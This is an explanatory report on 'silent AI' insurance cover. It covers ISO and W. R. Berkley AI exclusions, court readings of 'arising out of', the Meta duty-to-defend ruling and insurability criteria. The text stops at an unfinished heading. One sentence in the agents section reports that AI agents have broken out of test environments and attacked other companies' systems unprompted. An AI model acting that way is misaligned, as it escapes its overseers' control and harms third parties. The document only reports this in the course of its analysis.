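# Silent AI Cover: Why Insurers Are Excluding AI Losses and What Should Be Done About It

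## What silent AI cover is and how an exclusion takes effect

Silent AI cover is insurance that a business may have against losses caused by artificial intelligence because its policy neither expressly includes nor excludes them. Insurers settled the wording of most business policies before generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code, came into everyday use. That wording lists kinds of harm, such as an injury to a customer, and mostly doesn't specify what tool must cause them. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, and American insurers have been filing AI exclusions with state regulators since 2025. Other insurers have begun to sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI-caused losses. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers moving to affirmative wording while American ones concentrate on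 exclusions.

The change has become a public policy question. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen argues that companies will hold back from AI they cannot insure and that government should step in. Whether he is right depends partly on how much cover has actually been lost, which is hard to judge without knowing how an exclusion gets from a drafting committee into a customer's policy.

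### One claim under three policies

Suppose a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether bleach and a descaling product can go in the same bucket, and the chatbot answers that they can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The customer spends a week in hospital and then sues the shop.

The shop has a commercial general liability policy, the standard US business policy for injury, property damage and advertising injury to others. Its wording does not mention AI, so in most cases the insurer would struggle to show that a chatbot's bad advice differs from a shop assistant's. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, in *AI risk and insurance*, expects insurers to treat an injury from a malfunctioning AI system like any other defective product or operational failure. The insurer would probably pay the settlement, and it would also pay the shop's lawyers under its duty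 to defend, the obligation to fund a policyholder's legal defence. This is silent cover, for which the insurer never set a price.

Now suppose the policy carries an endorsement (a clause added to a standard policy that changes what it covers) excluding bodily injury arising out of generative AI. The insurer can then refuse the claim, and the shop would have to pay it itself.

A third possibility is affirmative cover. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US association of independent insurance agents (the Big “I”), describes a policy designed by the start-up Testudo that expressly covers injuries from relying on AI output. The shop would pay extra for it and would know whether it was covered. Insurers can also offer partial cover through a sublimit, which caps one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit.

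How safely a business can rely on a policy that doesn't mention AI depends on the claim. CSIS describes existing blanket policies as "generally agreed to cover AI", whereas Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns of uncertainty and disputes over claims. If a customer is poisoned, the shop's position is strong because general liability policies cover bodily injury. Its position is weaker when the type of harm is unfamiliar. American courts generally read unclear policy wording against the insurer that drafted it, which helps policyholders and gives insurers a reason to want an explicit clause.

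### Which policy might pay

Most companies of any size hold several liability policies. Which one might pay usually depends on the kind of legal claim, not the technology behind it, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’*. The same shop could face five quite different AI claims.

| Policy | What it is for | An AI claim it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury, property damage and advertising injury to others | A customer follows the chatbot's advice and is hurt |
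| Errors and omissions | Financial harm caused by faulty professional or technical services | A builder pays the shop for a materials estimate, and the AI tool gets it badly wrong |
| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and the cost of recovering from them | The chatbot gives one customer's personal details to another |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers over how they ran or described the company | Investors allege that the directors exaggerated what the company's AI could do |
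| Employment practices liability | Claims by staff and job applicants | A rejected applicant alleges that screening software discriminated |

Umbrella and excess policies sit above these and pay once a loss has used up the limit of the policy beneath. Some AI losses involve no lawsuit. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover a company's lost business if a logistics platform fails and its deliveries stop.

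Fenwick warns that because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a single event may not be covered by any of them. A firm might lose AI cover under its directors' policy, keep it under its cyber policy, and then face a claim that the plaintiff has framed as one of directors' liability. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes, and found affirmative, silent and excluded losses side by side. So whether a company has AI cover depends on the claim.

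### From a draft form to a customer's policy

An exclusion can be drafted, filed and approved without being used in a policy. Much of the alarm about losing cover comes from mistaking one of these earlier steps for use.

Drafting usually begins at the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. Insurers had asked for a way to deal with generative AI, according to Big “I”. Draft wording goes to advisory panels of participating insurers for comment (Verisk, *2025 Year in Review*). ISO published six standard generative AI forms in July 2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Insurers that use ISO's general liability policy can leave these forms off. An insurer can also write its own exclusion, as W. R. Berkley did with one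 so broad that the trade calls it "absolute".

ISO submits its forms to the states. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the proposed effective date for the general liability set. An announced form may not yet be in effect. When ISO announced its revised umbrella forms, it cautioned that it was not yet implementing the filing and that California had not yet approved it, according to the notice reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 7/28/2025* (2025).

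Insurers in the admitted market, meaning those licensed by a US state, must then file their own policy forms with that state's regulator. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record is a filing, so an insurer that files one form in thirty states can produce thirty records before any customer's cover changes. The count is also a poor guide to the use of exclusions by surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks outside the admitted market and generally do not need state approval for their wording. Some of them were using AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect.

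A state can approve a form outright, but under the "file-and-use" laws described in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an insurer may also treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set period. Some insurers file early just to start that period. The same article reports figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, showing that in the first months of 2026 regulators had approved over 41 percent of the generative AI exclusions and disapproved less than 1 percent. More than half had neither result. Where states did object, their reasons included overly broad wording, a missing definition of generative AI, the denial of any duty to defend, and conflict with new state AI laws.

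An exclusion changes a customer's cover only when the insurer adds it to their policy, normally at renewal, which is typically once a year. The insurer can add it for some customers and not others. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". The insurer AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

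Some of the old cover survives renewal. General liability policies usually work on an "occurrence" basis, so the policy in force when the injury happened pays, even if the lawsuit comes years later. If the chlorine gas hurt the customer in March and the shop's insurer added an AI exclusion in July, a lawsuit in September would still fall under the old wording. Errors and omissions, cyber, directors' and employment policies are usually "claims-made", so the policy that applies is the one in force when the claim arrives. A new exclusion in one of these policies can remove cover for a mistake the company made before the exclusion existed.

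### What reinsurers do

A reinsurer insures other insurers. It agrees to bear part of the losses on a block of policies in return for part of the premium, often under a yearly contract called a treaty. If the shop's insurer pays for the customer's injury, it may recover some of the money from its reinsurer. But if the treaty excludes AI and the shop's policy does not, the insurer bears the entire loss, so it has an obvious reason to copy the exclusion into the policies it sells.

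Reinsurers can therefore bring about exclusions in the policies of businesses they have never dealt with, and CSIS includes treaty wording among the things now setting the working rules for AI. States do not generally review reinsurance treaties as they review policy forms, so this pressure is harder to trace than an exclusion an insurer files with a state. Reinsurers have a particular reason to worry about AI because they make money by combining risks that are unlikely to produce losses at the same time, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Even so, Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

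### Silent cyber

Insurers have had a similar experience with computer attacks. For years, ordinary property and liability policies did not mention these attacks, and insurers discovered from claims that they had been covering them. The industry called this "silent cyber".

The best-known case began in June 2017 with NotPetya, destructive software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed under its "all risks" property insurance, which covers any cause of damage that the policy does not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that the exclusion concerned traditional warfare and that the insurers had not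 reworded it to warn customers that it applied to cyberattacks. An appeal court agreed in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

That dispute was about a war clause, but it alarmed the industry because property insurers could owe such a sum for malicious software, and an exclusion written for another purpose would not protect them. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* traces the effort to fix this to a 2019 bulletin from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which required insurers to make clear whether they covered cyber losses. Kennedys' *Silent AI* records that Lloyd's required every policy on a customer's own property either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly. Extending this work across the different types of insurance took several years.

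Insurers want to avoid a repeat because silent cover leaves them with a risk they charged nothing for and set no separate limit on. They also cannot see accumulation, the build-up of exposure to a single event that would cause losses under many policies at once. "Accumulation is dangerous if you're not aware of it," Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group said at the September 2026 reinsurance meeting in Monte Carlo, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility*.

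The parallel with cyber is imperfect. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes found no equivalent AI product in the admitted market in August 2026. Insurance Insider also doubts that the approach used for cyber will work for AI, because AI is harder to separate from the rest of what a business does.

### November 2025 to December 2026

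- November 2025: The *Financial Times* reports on insurers' requests to exclude AI, including W. R. Berkley's.
- 1 January 2026: ISO's general liability exclusions take effect as optional forms.
- February 2026: Insurers' supporting filings reach their monthly peak, 413 in the Trades Coverage count.
- 23 April 2026: The technology news site *The Information* reports that state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.
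- 27 April 2026: Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) reports from Australia that insurers are "moving to shut down AI exposures". The article was circulating again in September, when readers could easily take it for new evidence. It rests on Lander & Rogers, whose own account is milder: references to AI in policies had been rare, and many AI-related losses would probably remain covered in the immediate future.
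- June 2026: The British insurer CFC writes explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines.
- 31 July 2026: The Trades Coverage count reaches 4,078 filing records.
- September 2026: Allen's paper appears, as does a report on AI insurance from the research institute RAND. Troitzsch's warning in Monte Carlo comes on 7 September.
- December 2026: Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, predicts a new round of disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

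## What the new exclusions say and which claims they remove

Insurers can exclude generative AI from a general liability policy by attaching one of three short ISO forms dated January 2026. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is much broader, but Berkley wrote it for other kinds of policy. A business can therefore lose cover for one sort of AI claim and keep it for another.

### The three standard forms

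A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of wrongs that includes defamation, some invasions of privacy and copying another firm's slogan. PropertyCasualty360 reprints the wording of the three forms:

- CG 40 47 removes losses arising out of generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
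- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only. A hardware shop with this form would lose cover for a defamatory AI-written advertisement but keep it for the customer who breathed chlorine gas on its chatbot's advice.
- CG 35 08 changes a separate document, the products/completed operations coverage part, which insures a business for goods it has sold and work it has finished. It removes bodily injury and property damage. A manufacturer might lose cover if a heater caught fire because the buyer followed AI-written instructions.

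All three forms define generative AI as any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. According to Big “I”, Verisk drew on definitions from government bodies and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association.

Whether a system counts as generative depends on what it can do, whatever the business used it for. A large language model that a company uses only to sort complaints into "urgent" and "routine" still qualifies, because it can write text even if the company never publishes any. Other kinds of AI are harder to classify. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods on a production line. The manufacturer would argue that the system isn't generative because it creates no text or pictures. The insurer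 could answer that "pass" is a "response", a word the forms don't define.

The forms also don't specify whose AI must be involved. Suppose a supplier used AI to write the safety label on a bottle of bleach, and the label was wrong. The hardware shop's insurer could try to rely on the exclusion even if the shop itself had never used AI.

PropertyCasualty360's commentary says the exclusions clarify that ISO's programme never contemplated generative AI. But it also says that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because nothing specifically excluded these losses before. A policyholder in a dispute over an older policy without these exclusions could quote the second point, since an exclusion can only reduce cover that already existed.

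### How American courts read "arising out of"

Insurers used the phrase "arising out of" in liability policies long before AI, and courts in most states read it broadly. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court explained that the phrase requires only that the harm would not have happened without the thing in question, even if that thing was not the direct cause. The Florida Supreme Court read it similarly in *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity* (2005). Cities had sued a gun maker over the cost of shootings, and the gun maker's policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The court held that the exclusion applied even though other people had fired the guns. It required only some connection between the product and the injury, beyond coincidence.

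On that reading, CG 40 47 would easily defeat the poisoned customer's claim, and it could also defeat claims in which AI played a much smaller part. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Construction firms now use AI for estimating, scheduling, safety and design coordination. Suppose AI scheduling software mistakenly sends two crews to the same scaffold, and it collapses under their weight. The exclusion could apply because the second crew would not have been there without the software's mistake.

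Policyholders can draw on two state rulings to contest the exclusions. South Carolina's supreme court held in *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993) that "arising out of" in an exclusion means "caused by", which is a stricter test for the insurer to meet. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), California's supreme court considered a man who had filed down the trigger of his pistol, which went off and hit a passenger while he was driving off-road. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the insurer still had to pay because the altered trigger was an independent cause that the policy covered. A Californian shop could similarly argue that a misleading shelf sign, as well as the chatbot, led the customer to mix the two products. Many property policies block this argument with a clause that removes cover whatever else contributed to the loss, but ISO's generative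 AI forms have no such clause.

### Berkley's exclusion

Berkley intended its exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Fiduciary liability insurance pays for claims over how a company runs its employees' pension and benefit plans. Berkley is not the only one, as Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that "some insurers" are introducing absolute exclusions.

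Berkley's definition of AI is far wider than ISO's. As Jones Day quotes it, it covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including predictions, recommendations and decisions as well as content. The vision system on the production line clearly qualifies, and so would most credit scoring models and fraud detectors. Berkley seems to have taken most of this wording from the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2023 for AI policy. A government can adopt a definition this wide and still impose duties only on dangerous uses, but an exclusion with the same definition removes cover for every use.

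The exclusion applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of matters. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who act for policyholders, sets out several of them, and Insurance Journal and CSIS give others. The list includes:

- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, including content that anyone creates or distributes with it
- products or services that incorporate AI
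- a failure to notice that content came from somebody else's AI, such as a faked voice message from a supplier
- the company's own policies and procedures on AI
- a breach of any legal duty concerning the use of AI
- statements, disclosures or representations about AI
- alleged violations of laws on AI or on AI disclosures
- demands or legal requirements that the company investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks.

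A company that has never used AI could therefore lose cover, for instance if clients sued it for trusting a faked message. Directors are particularly exposed. Investors may allege that they exaggerated what the company's AI could do, played down the threat AI posed to its business, or let staff use AI without proper rules. The exclusion could remove cover for any of these claims, even though much of the purpose of directors' insurance is to cover claims about what directors said and how they supervised the company. Policyholder Pulse cites a real example, *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, a securities suit over a data company's statements about AI.

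### Sublimits

An insurer worried about AI losses can also cap what it pays for them. CSIS describes insurers that keep AI losses in cyber and errors and omissions policies but pay only up to a small fraction of the overall limit.

Suppose the hardware shop has a cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a $250,000 sublimit for AI. Its chatbot leaks customers' details, and the claims come to $1 million. The insurer pays $250,000 and the shop pays the other $750,000, whereas with an exclusion the shop would pay the full $1 million.

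The sublimit is clearly better for the shop, and it might cover a small claim completely. But in cyber and errors and omissions policies, the insurer usually counts legal fees towards the limit, so a hard-fought lawsuit could use up the $250,000 before anyone discusses a settlement. Excess policies often don't help, because a payment capped at $250,000 doesn't use up the main limit beneath them. And if the insurer defines the losses subject to the cap as broadly as Berkley's wording does, cover for a loss in which AI played a minor part could fall from $5 million to $250,000.

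### Three claims compared

The table assumes that the shop has bought the usual policy for each claim and that no older exclusion applies.

| Claim | Policy that doesn't mention AI | ISO forms | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer is hurt after following a chatbot's advice | General liability probably pays | CG 40 47 removes the cover, CG 40 48 leaves it | Not meant for general liability, so the cover stays |
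| A rival sues for defamation over AI-written advertising | General liability probably pays under Coverage B | CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 both remove the cover | General liability still pays, but any defamation cover under an errors and omissions policy goes |
| Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | Directors' and officers' policy probably pays | No effect, because the forms don't change this policy | Removes the cover |

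Berkley's exclusion, the broadest, therefore has no effect on claims for the physical injury that people tend to imagine when they hear that insurers are dropping AI. ISO's CG 40 47 is narrower but does affect those claims. An insurer could copy Berkley's wording into a general liability policy, and then the first two claims would fail as well.

Older exclusions can still defeat these claims. A general liability insurer needn't pay for a statement the shop published knowing it was false. Directors' policies generally exclude fraud, but usually only once a court has made a final finding of it, so the insurer pays for the defence until then.

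### Whether a mention of AI is enough

Writing for CSIS, Allen argues that Berkley's wording makes cover depend on what a plaintiff alleges. By his account, a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a company of its insurance just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. He is right that cover depends on the allegations, but he overstates the effect of merely mentioning AI.

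The word "alleged" matters because courts mostly judge an insurer's duty to defend from the complaint, whereas its duty to pay the settlement or judgment depends more on what happened. Suppose a client sues an accountancy firm, alleging that its AI tool made a mistake in a tax return, but the firm has no such tool and a junior employee made the mistake. If the exclusion applied only to losses arising out of AI, the insurer might refuse to defend the firm at first, but it would owe the judgment once the facts were established. Under an exclusion for "actual or alleged" use, the insurer can argue that the false allegation releases it from both duties.

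ISO's AI forms don't contain the word "alleged". ISO's new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, which PropertyCasualty360 also reprints from the same filing, both apply to "actual or alleged" acts. The omission from the AI forms therefore looks deliberate, and a policyholder's lawyer would certainly point that out.

The Berkley exclusion probably doesn't remove a claim that mentions AI only in passing. Allen describes it as barring any claim "involving" actual or alleged use of AI, but the filed text requires the claim to be based upon, arise out of or be attributable to that use. For example, shareholders might sue over a finance director's embezzlement, and their complaint might mention as background that the company sells an AI scheduling app that played no part in the theft. Even a court that read "arising out of" very loosely would have trouble connecting the two.

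Some general rules of insurance law also help the policyholder. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read unclear wording against the insurer. In many states, an insurer with a duty to defend must defend the entire lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. The insurer would probably still have to defend the accountancy firm if the client also alleged that a partner failed to check the return. This protection is weaker in directors' insurance, one of the types of insurance Berkley's exclusion was meant for. Many large companies' directors' policies only reimburse legal costs and let the insurer split them between covered and uncovered allegations.

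A plaintiff's lawyer who wants an insurer to fund a settlement may leave AI out of the complaint if mentioning it would put that money at risk. This works when AI is a side issue, but it is little use to shareholders whose whole case is that the company lied about its AI.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have given little guidance on the AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was not yet a bellwether case. She expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions policies and directors' policies.

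Allen relies instead on a February 2026 ruling that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. He describes the ruling as "what silence looks like when it is tested," but it didn't depend on the policies' silence.

Delaware Superior Court's *Corrected Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. They generally alleged that Meta designed features of Facebook and Instagram to exploit psychological vulnerabilities and deliberately aimed those features at minors. The policies covered harm caused by an "accident". California law governed the dispute, and Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) sets out the state's two-step test. A court first asks whether the complaints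 allege anything other than deliberate conduct. If they don't, it asks whether they describe an additional, unexpected and independent event that may have caused the damage. The Delaware court found neither. It reasoned that maximising engagement was a business choice and that addiction was a foreseeable result, drawing on Californian decisions about opioids and gun accessories.

Meta asked the court to reconsider after a Los Angeles trial ended in March with a negligence verdict against it. Meta argued that if a jury could find it negligent, a jury could also find that the harm was accidental. Judge Sheldon Rennie disagreed. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC’s Motion for Reargument* (2026) explains that under California law a company can be liable for negligence without an "accident" in the insurance sense. It adds that the duty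 to defend depends on what the complaints alleged and what the insurers knew when Meta asked them to defend it, so a later verdict does not affect that duty. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

The policies explicitly covered accidents, and that limit decided the case. Allen wants regulators to make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. There are good arguments for that, but Meta's insurers could have declared that they covered social media and still won on this ground.

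The ruling matters for AI because it shows that a company can lack cover even if its policy has no AI exclusion. If parents alleged that a developer had built a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible, its insurers could make the same argument. The hardware shop is in a better position because, although it chose to install a chatbot, the answer about bleach looks much more like an unexpected event. The shop's position would be weaker if the complaint alleged that it had known about earlier dangerous answers and left the chatbot running.

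### The objection to broad exclusions

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, have begun to object in public. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said on an earnings call in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

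Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, made the better argument that much AI risk develops from risks insurers already cover, and that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. He was not certain that any risk is wholly unique to AI. In the scaffold collapse, for example, an insurer applying CG 40 47 would have to work out whether the second crew was there because of the software, the site manager who accepted its schedule, or both. The more businesses build AI into ordinary work, the more often insurers will face that question, including in claims that nobody would think of as being about AI.

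Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that cover more. The consumer group United Policyholders reaches a similar view from the buyer's side. Its *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that insurers also responded to Covid-19, cryptocurrency and the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS with broad exclusions, which they adjusted over time, and it advises policyholders to negotiate. Given the wording of the AI exclusions, a business could ask its insurer to delete "alleged", to exclude only AI that the business itself operates, or to apply the exclusion only where AI was the main cause of the loss.

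Joe Lam of Verisk gave the insurers' reply in Insurance Journal. He described insurance as an exchange in which the insurer accepts a risk for a premium, and said underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they are unable to judge "might just walk away". A shop with CG 40 47 still has cover when a customer slips on a wet floor, which it would not have if its insurer had left the market.

That is a sound defence of having an exclusion available, but it is less convincing for wording as wide as Berkley's. An underwriter might well need protection from a faulty model, but that doesn't justify removing directors' cover for every statement they make about AI. Lam's reply also does not answer Studer's point, because an insurer that excludes AI still has to separate AI from everything else when a claim arrives. Competition may narrow the wording before the courts do. McMullin told Insurance Journal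 that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

### Agents and the word "user"

CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was working on exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as ordering stock or changing files. CSIS says in one place that ISO is drafting these exclusions and in another that Verisk is still weighing them.

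The existing ISO forms probably apply to most agents, because most run on language models that can write text and code. A separate exclusion could still be useful to an insurer willing to cover a chatbot's bad advice but not software that acts on its own. It could also apply to agents that don't generate content in any ordinary sense.

Many of the losses that agents cause would fall outside general liability insurance anyway. If the hardware shop's purchasing agent orders 10,000 litres of bleach instead of 100, or deletes the customer database, nobody is injured. The shop would try to claim on its cyber or errors and omissions policy, but insurers wrote many of those policies assuming that a person would be at the keyboard. Saini reports that agents have already broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems without being instructed to.

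A review of one such incident, written with input from roughly 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber and technology errors and omissions policies define "user". CSIS explains that if the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The agent that deleted the database was not a hacker, because the shop had given it access, and it was not an employee or contractor either. A policy that covers break-ins by outsiders and errors by users might therefore not pay for the deletion.

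The effect of adding AI agents to the definition of "user" depends on where else the policy uses the word. The change would help the policyholder under a clause that covers users' mistakes, but it could hurt them under a clause that excludes damage users cause deliberately, because the insurer could then argue that an agent meant to delete files.

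## Why insurers are excluding AI losses

Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding AI losses. They have charged nothing extra for the risk, they can't see how their customers use the technology, and a fault in one popular model could bring them thousands of claims in the same year. The last reason is the most serious, because an insurer that knew the average loss exactly might still be unable to offer cover at a price customers would pay.

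### Cover without a price

General liability insurers do not currently model AI risks, ask about them before accepting a customer, or price them into premiums, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, summarised in Carrier Management (2026). Lockton Re expects a growing gap between what these insurers mean to cover and what their policies oblige them to cover.

Insurers typically base a shop's general liability premium on its sales and line of business. The hardware shop therefore pays the same whether customers get their advice from a shop assistant or a chatbot. But a chatbot can repeat a wrong answer about bleach to everyone who asks, at any hour, until somebody notices.

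The premium already allows for some bad advice from staff, so the insurer has collected something for this risk. If the chatbot does the same job no worse, the price may be about right. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage underwriting at Lloyd's, similarly compares relying on AI with relying on junior staff, and suggests that the difference may be one of scale. But the insurer has no basis for deciding how much to add to the premium or take off it.

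Insurers normally raise prices that are too low once the claims come in. This is slow in general liability, where claims can arrive years after a policy has ended. Asbestos claims under decades-old policies helped bring Lloyd's close to collapse in the early 1990s. An insurer that waits for good evidence about AI may sell several years of underpriced policies before that evidence arrives.

### The growth in lawsuits

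Insurers have so few claims to study that they have looked at lawsuits instead. According to CSIS, the start-up Testudo calculated that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 percent in the last year of that period. Captive.com's *Gallagher Re* puts the total at more than 700.

The 137 percent increase is more informative than the almost elevenfold one, because ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022 and nearly any count that starts in 2021 would show enormous growth. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, cite McKinsey surveys in which the share of organisations using generative AI rose only from 65 to 71 percent between early 2024 and 2025. New users therefore don't explain the jump in lawsuits, though heavier use by existing ones might.

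Many of the lawsuits would never reach a hardware shop's insurer. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 60 percent of the generative AI cases in one database RAND examined concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Wolfe Research has a more relevant figure for ordinary insurers. It estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent in a year. Captive.com reports fewer for the whole period from 2020, so the two counts must define an AI lawsuit differently.

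Much of the evidence about unpriced AI risk comes from companies that sell AI insurance. Testudo helped produce the Gallagher Re report that included its lawsuit figures, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. Lockton Re wrote its report with Armilla AI, an agency that sells only AI cover (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), another specialist, says more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products.

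These companies gain when insurers worry about silent cover and when businesses worry about losing it. Their figures may still be right. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the AIUC report, and anyone can check the number of lawsuits. But it would be useful to have the same figures from a source with nothing to gain.

### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI in October 2025 for the Geneva Association, a think tank whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. They rated each criterion green if generative AI posed a minimal challenge, yellow if it posed some challenge and red if it violated the criterion under traditional insurance. CSIS counts three reds, five yellows and one green.

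| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | Yellow or green |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Faulty code or a persistent error could disrupt many services | Red |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate and predictable | Costs vary widely and there is little past data | Red |
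| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate their rate | Data are scarce now, but should be sufficient in the medium term | Yellow or green |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check customers' systems and safeguards | Red |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the cost and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | Yellow |
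| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Yellow |
| Public policy | Cover fits with society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Yellow |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and makes liability clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing | Yellow |

CSIS describes yellow ratings for the two market criteria and the two social criteria, so either randomness or loss frequency has the remaining yellow rating and the other has the green one.

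Allen's summary of his paper wrongly lists loss frequency, instead of average loss, as a failed criterion, and wrongly says that all six other criteria are at risk. The body of the paper gets both points right. The first error matters because Jia and colleagues expect there to be enough losses to estimate frequency in the medium term, so a reader of the summary would mistake one of the more temporary problems for one of the worst.

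On average loss, Allen argues that one kind of failure, AI confidently producing false content, has cost between 812 Canadian dollars and $1.5 billion. Air Canada paid the smaller sum to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed. The larger is Anthropic's copyright settlement, which concerned pirated books, not false content. Allen also includes $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who impersonated its executives with deepfakes, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google that is not yet a loss. These cases would fall under different policies, and some involve developers whose risks are very different from a shop's.

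A wide range of losses is normal in insurance. A fire can scorch a carpet or destroy a refinery, and fire insurers cope because they have long records of how often each happens and to what sort of building. The lack of such records for AI is a good reason for the red rating, and Allen's examples add little to it.

Jia and colleagues call their evaluation "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion, accepting that people might disagree over which ratings should be yellow and which red. They urge insurers to start testing AI products without waiting for perfect data, and they don't treat a red rating as a reason to stay out of the market. They point out that the first cyber policies of the late 1990s offered narrow cover with very low limits. Allen uses the same ratings to conclude that AI "does not yet pass".

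The Geneva Association also separates generative AI from older systems that sort data or make predictions. It considers the older systems relatively insurable because they do narrow tasks and their errors are easier to predict. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to both kinds. An insurer could cite the Geneva Association's report to support ISO's generative AI forms, but could not so easily use it to justify removing cover for a credit scoring model.

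### What insurers can't see

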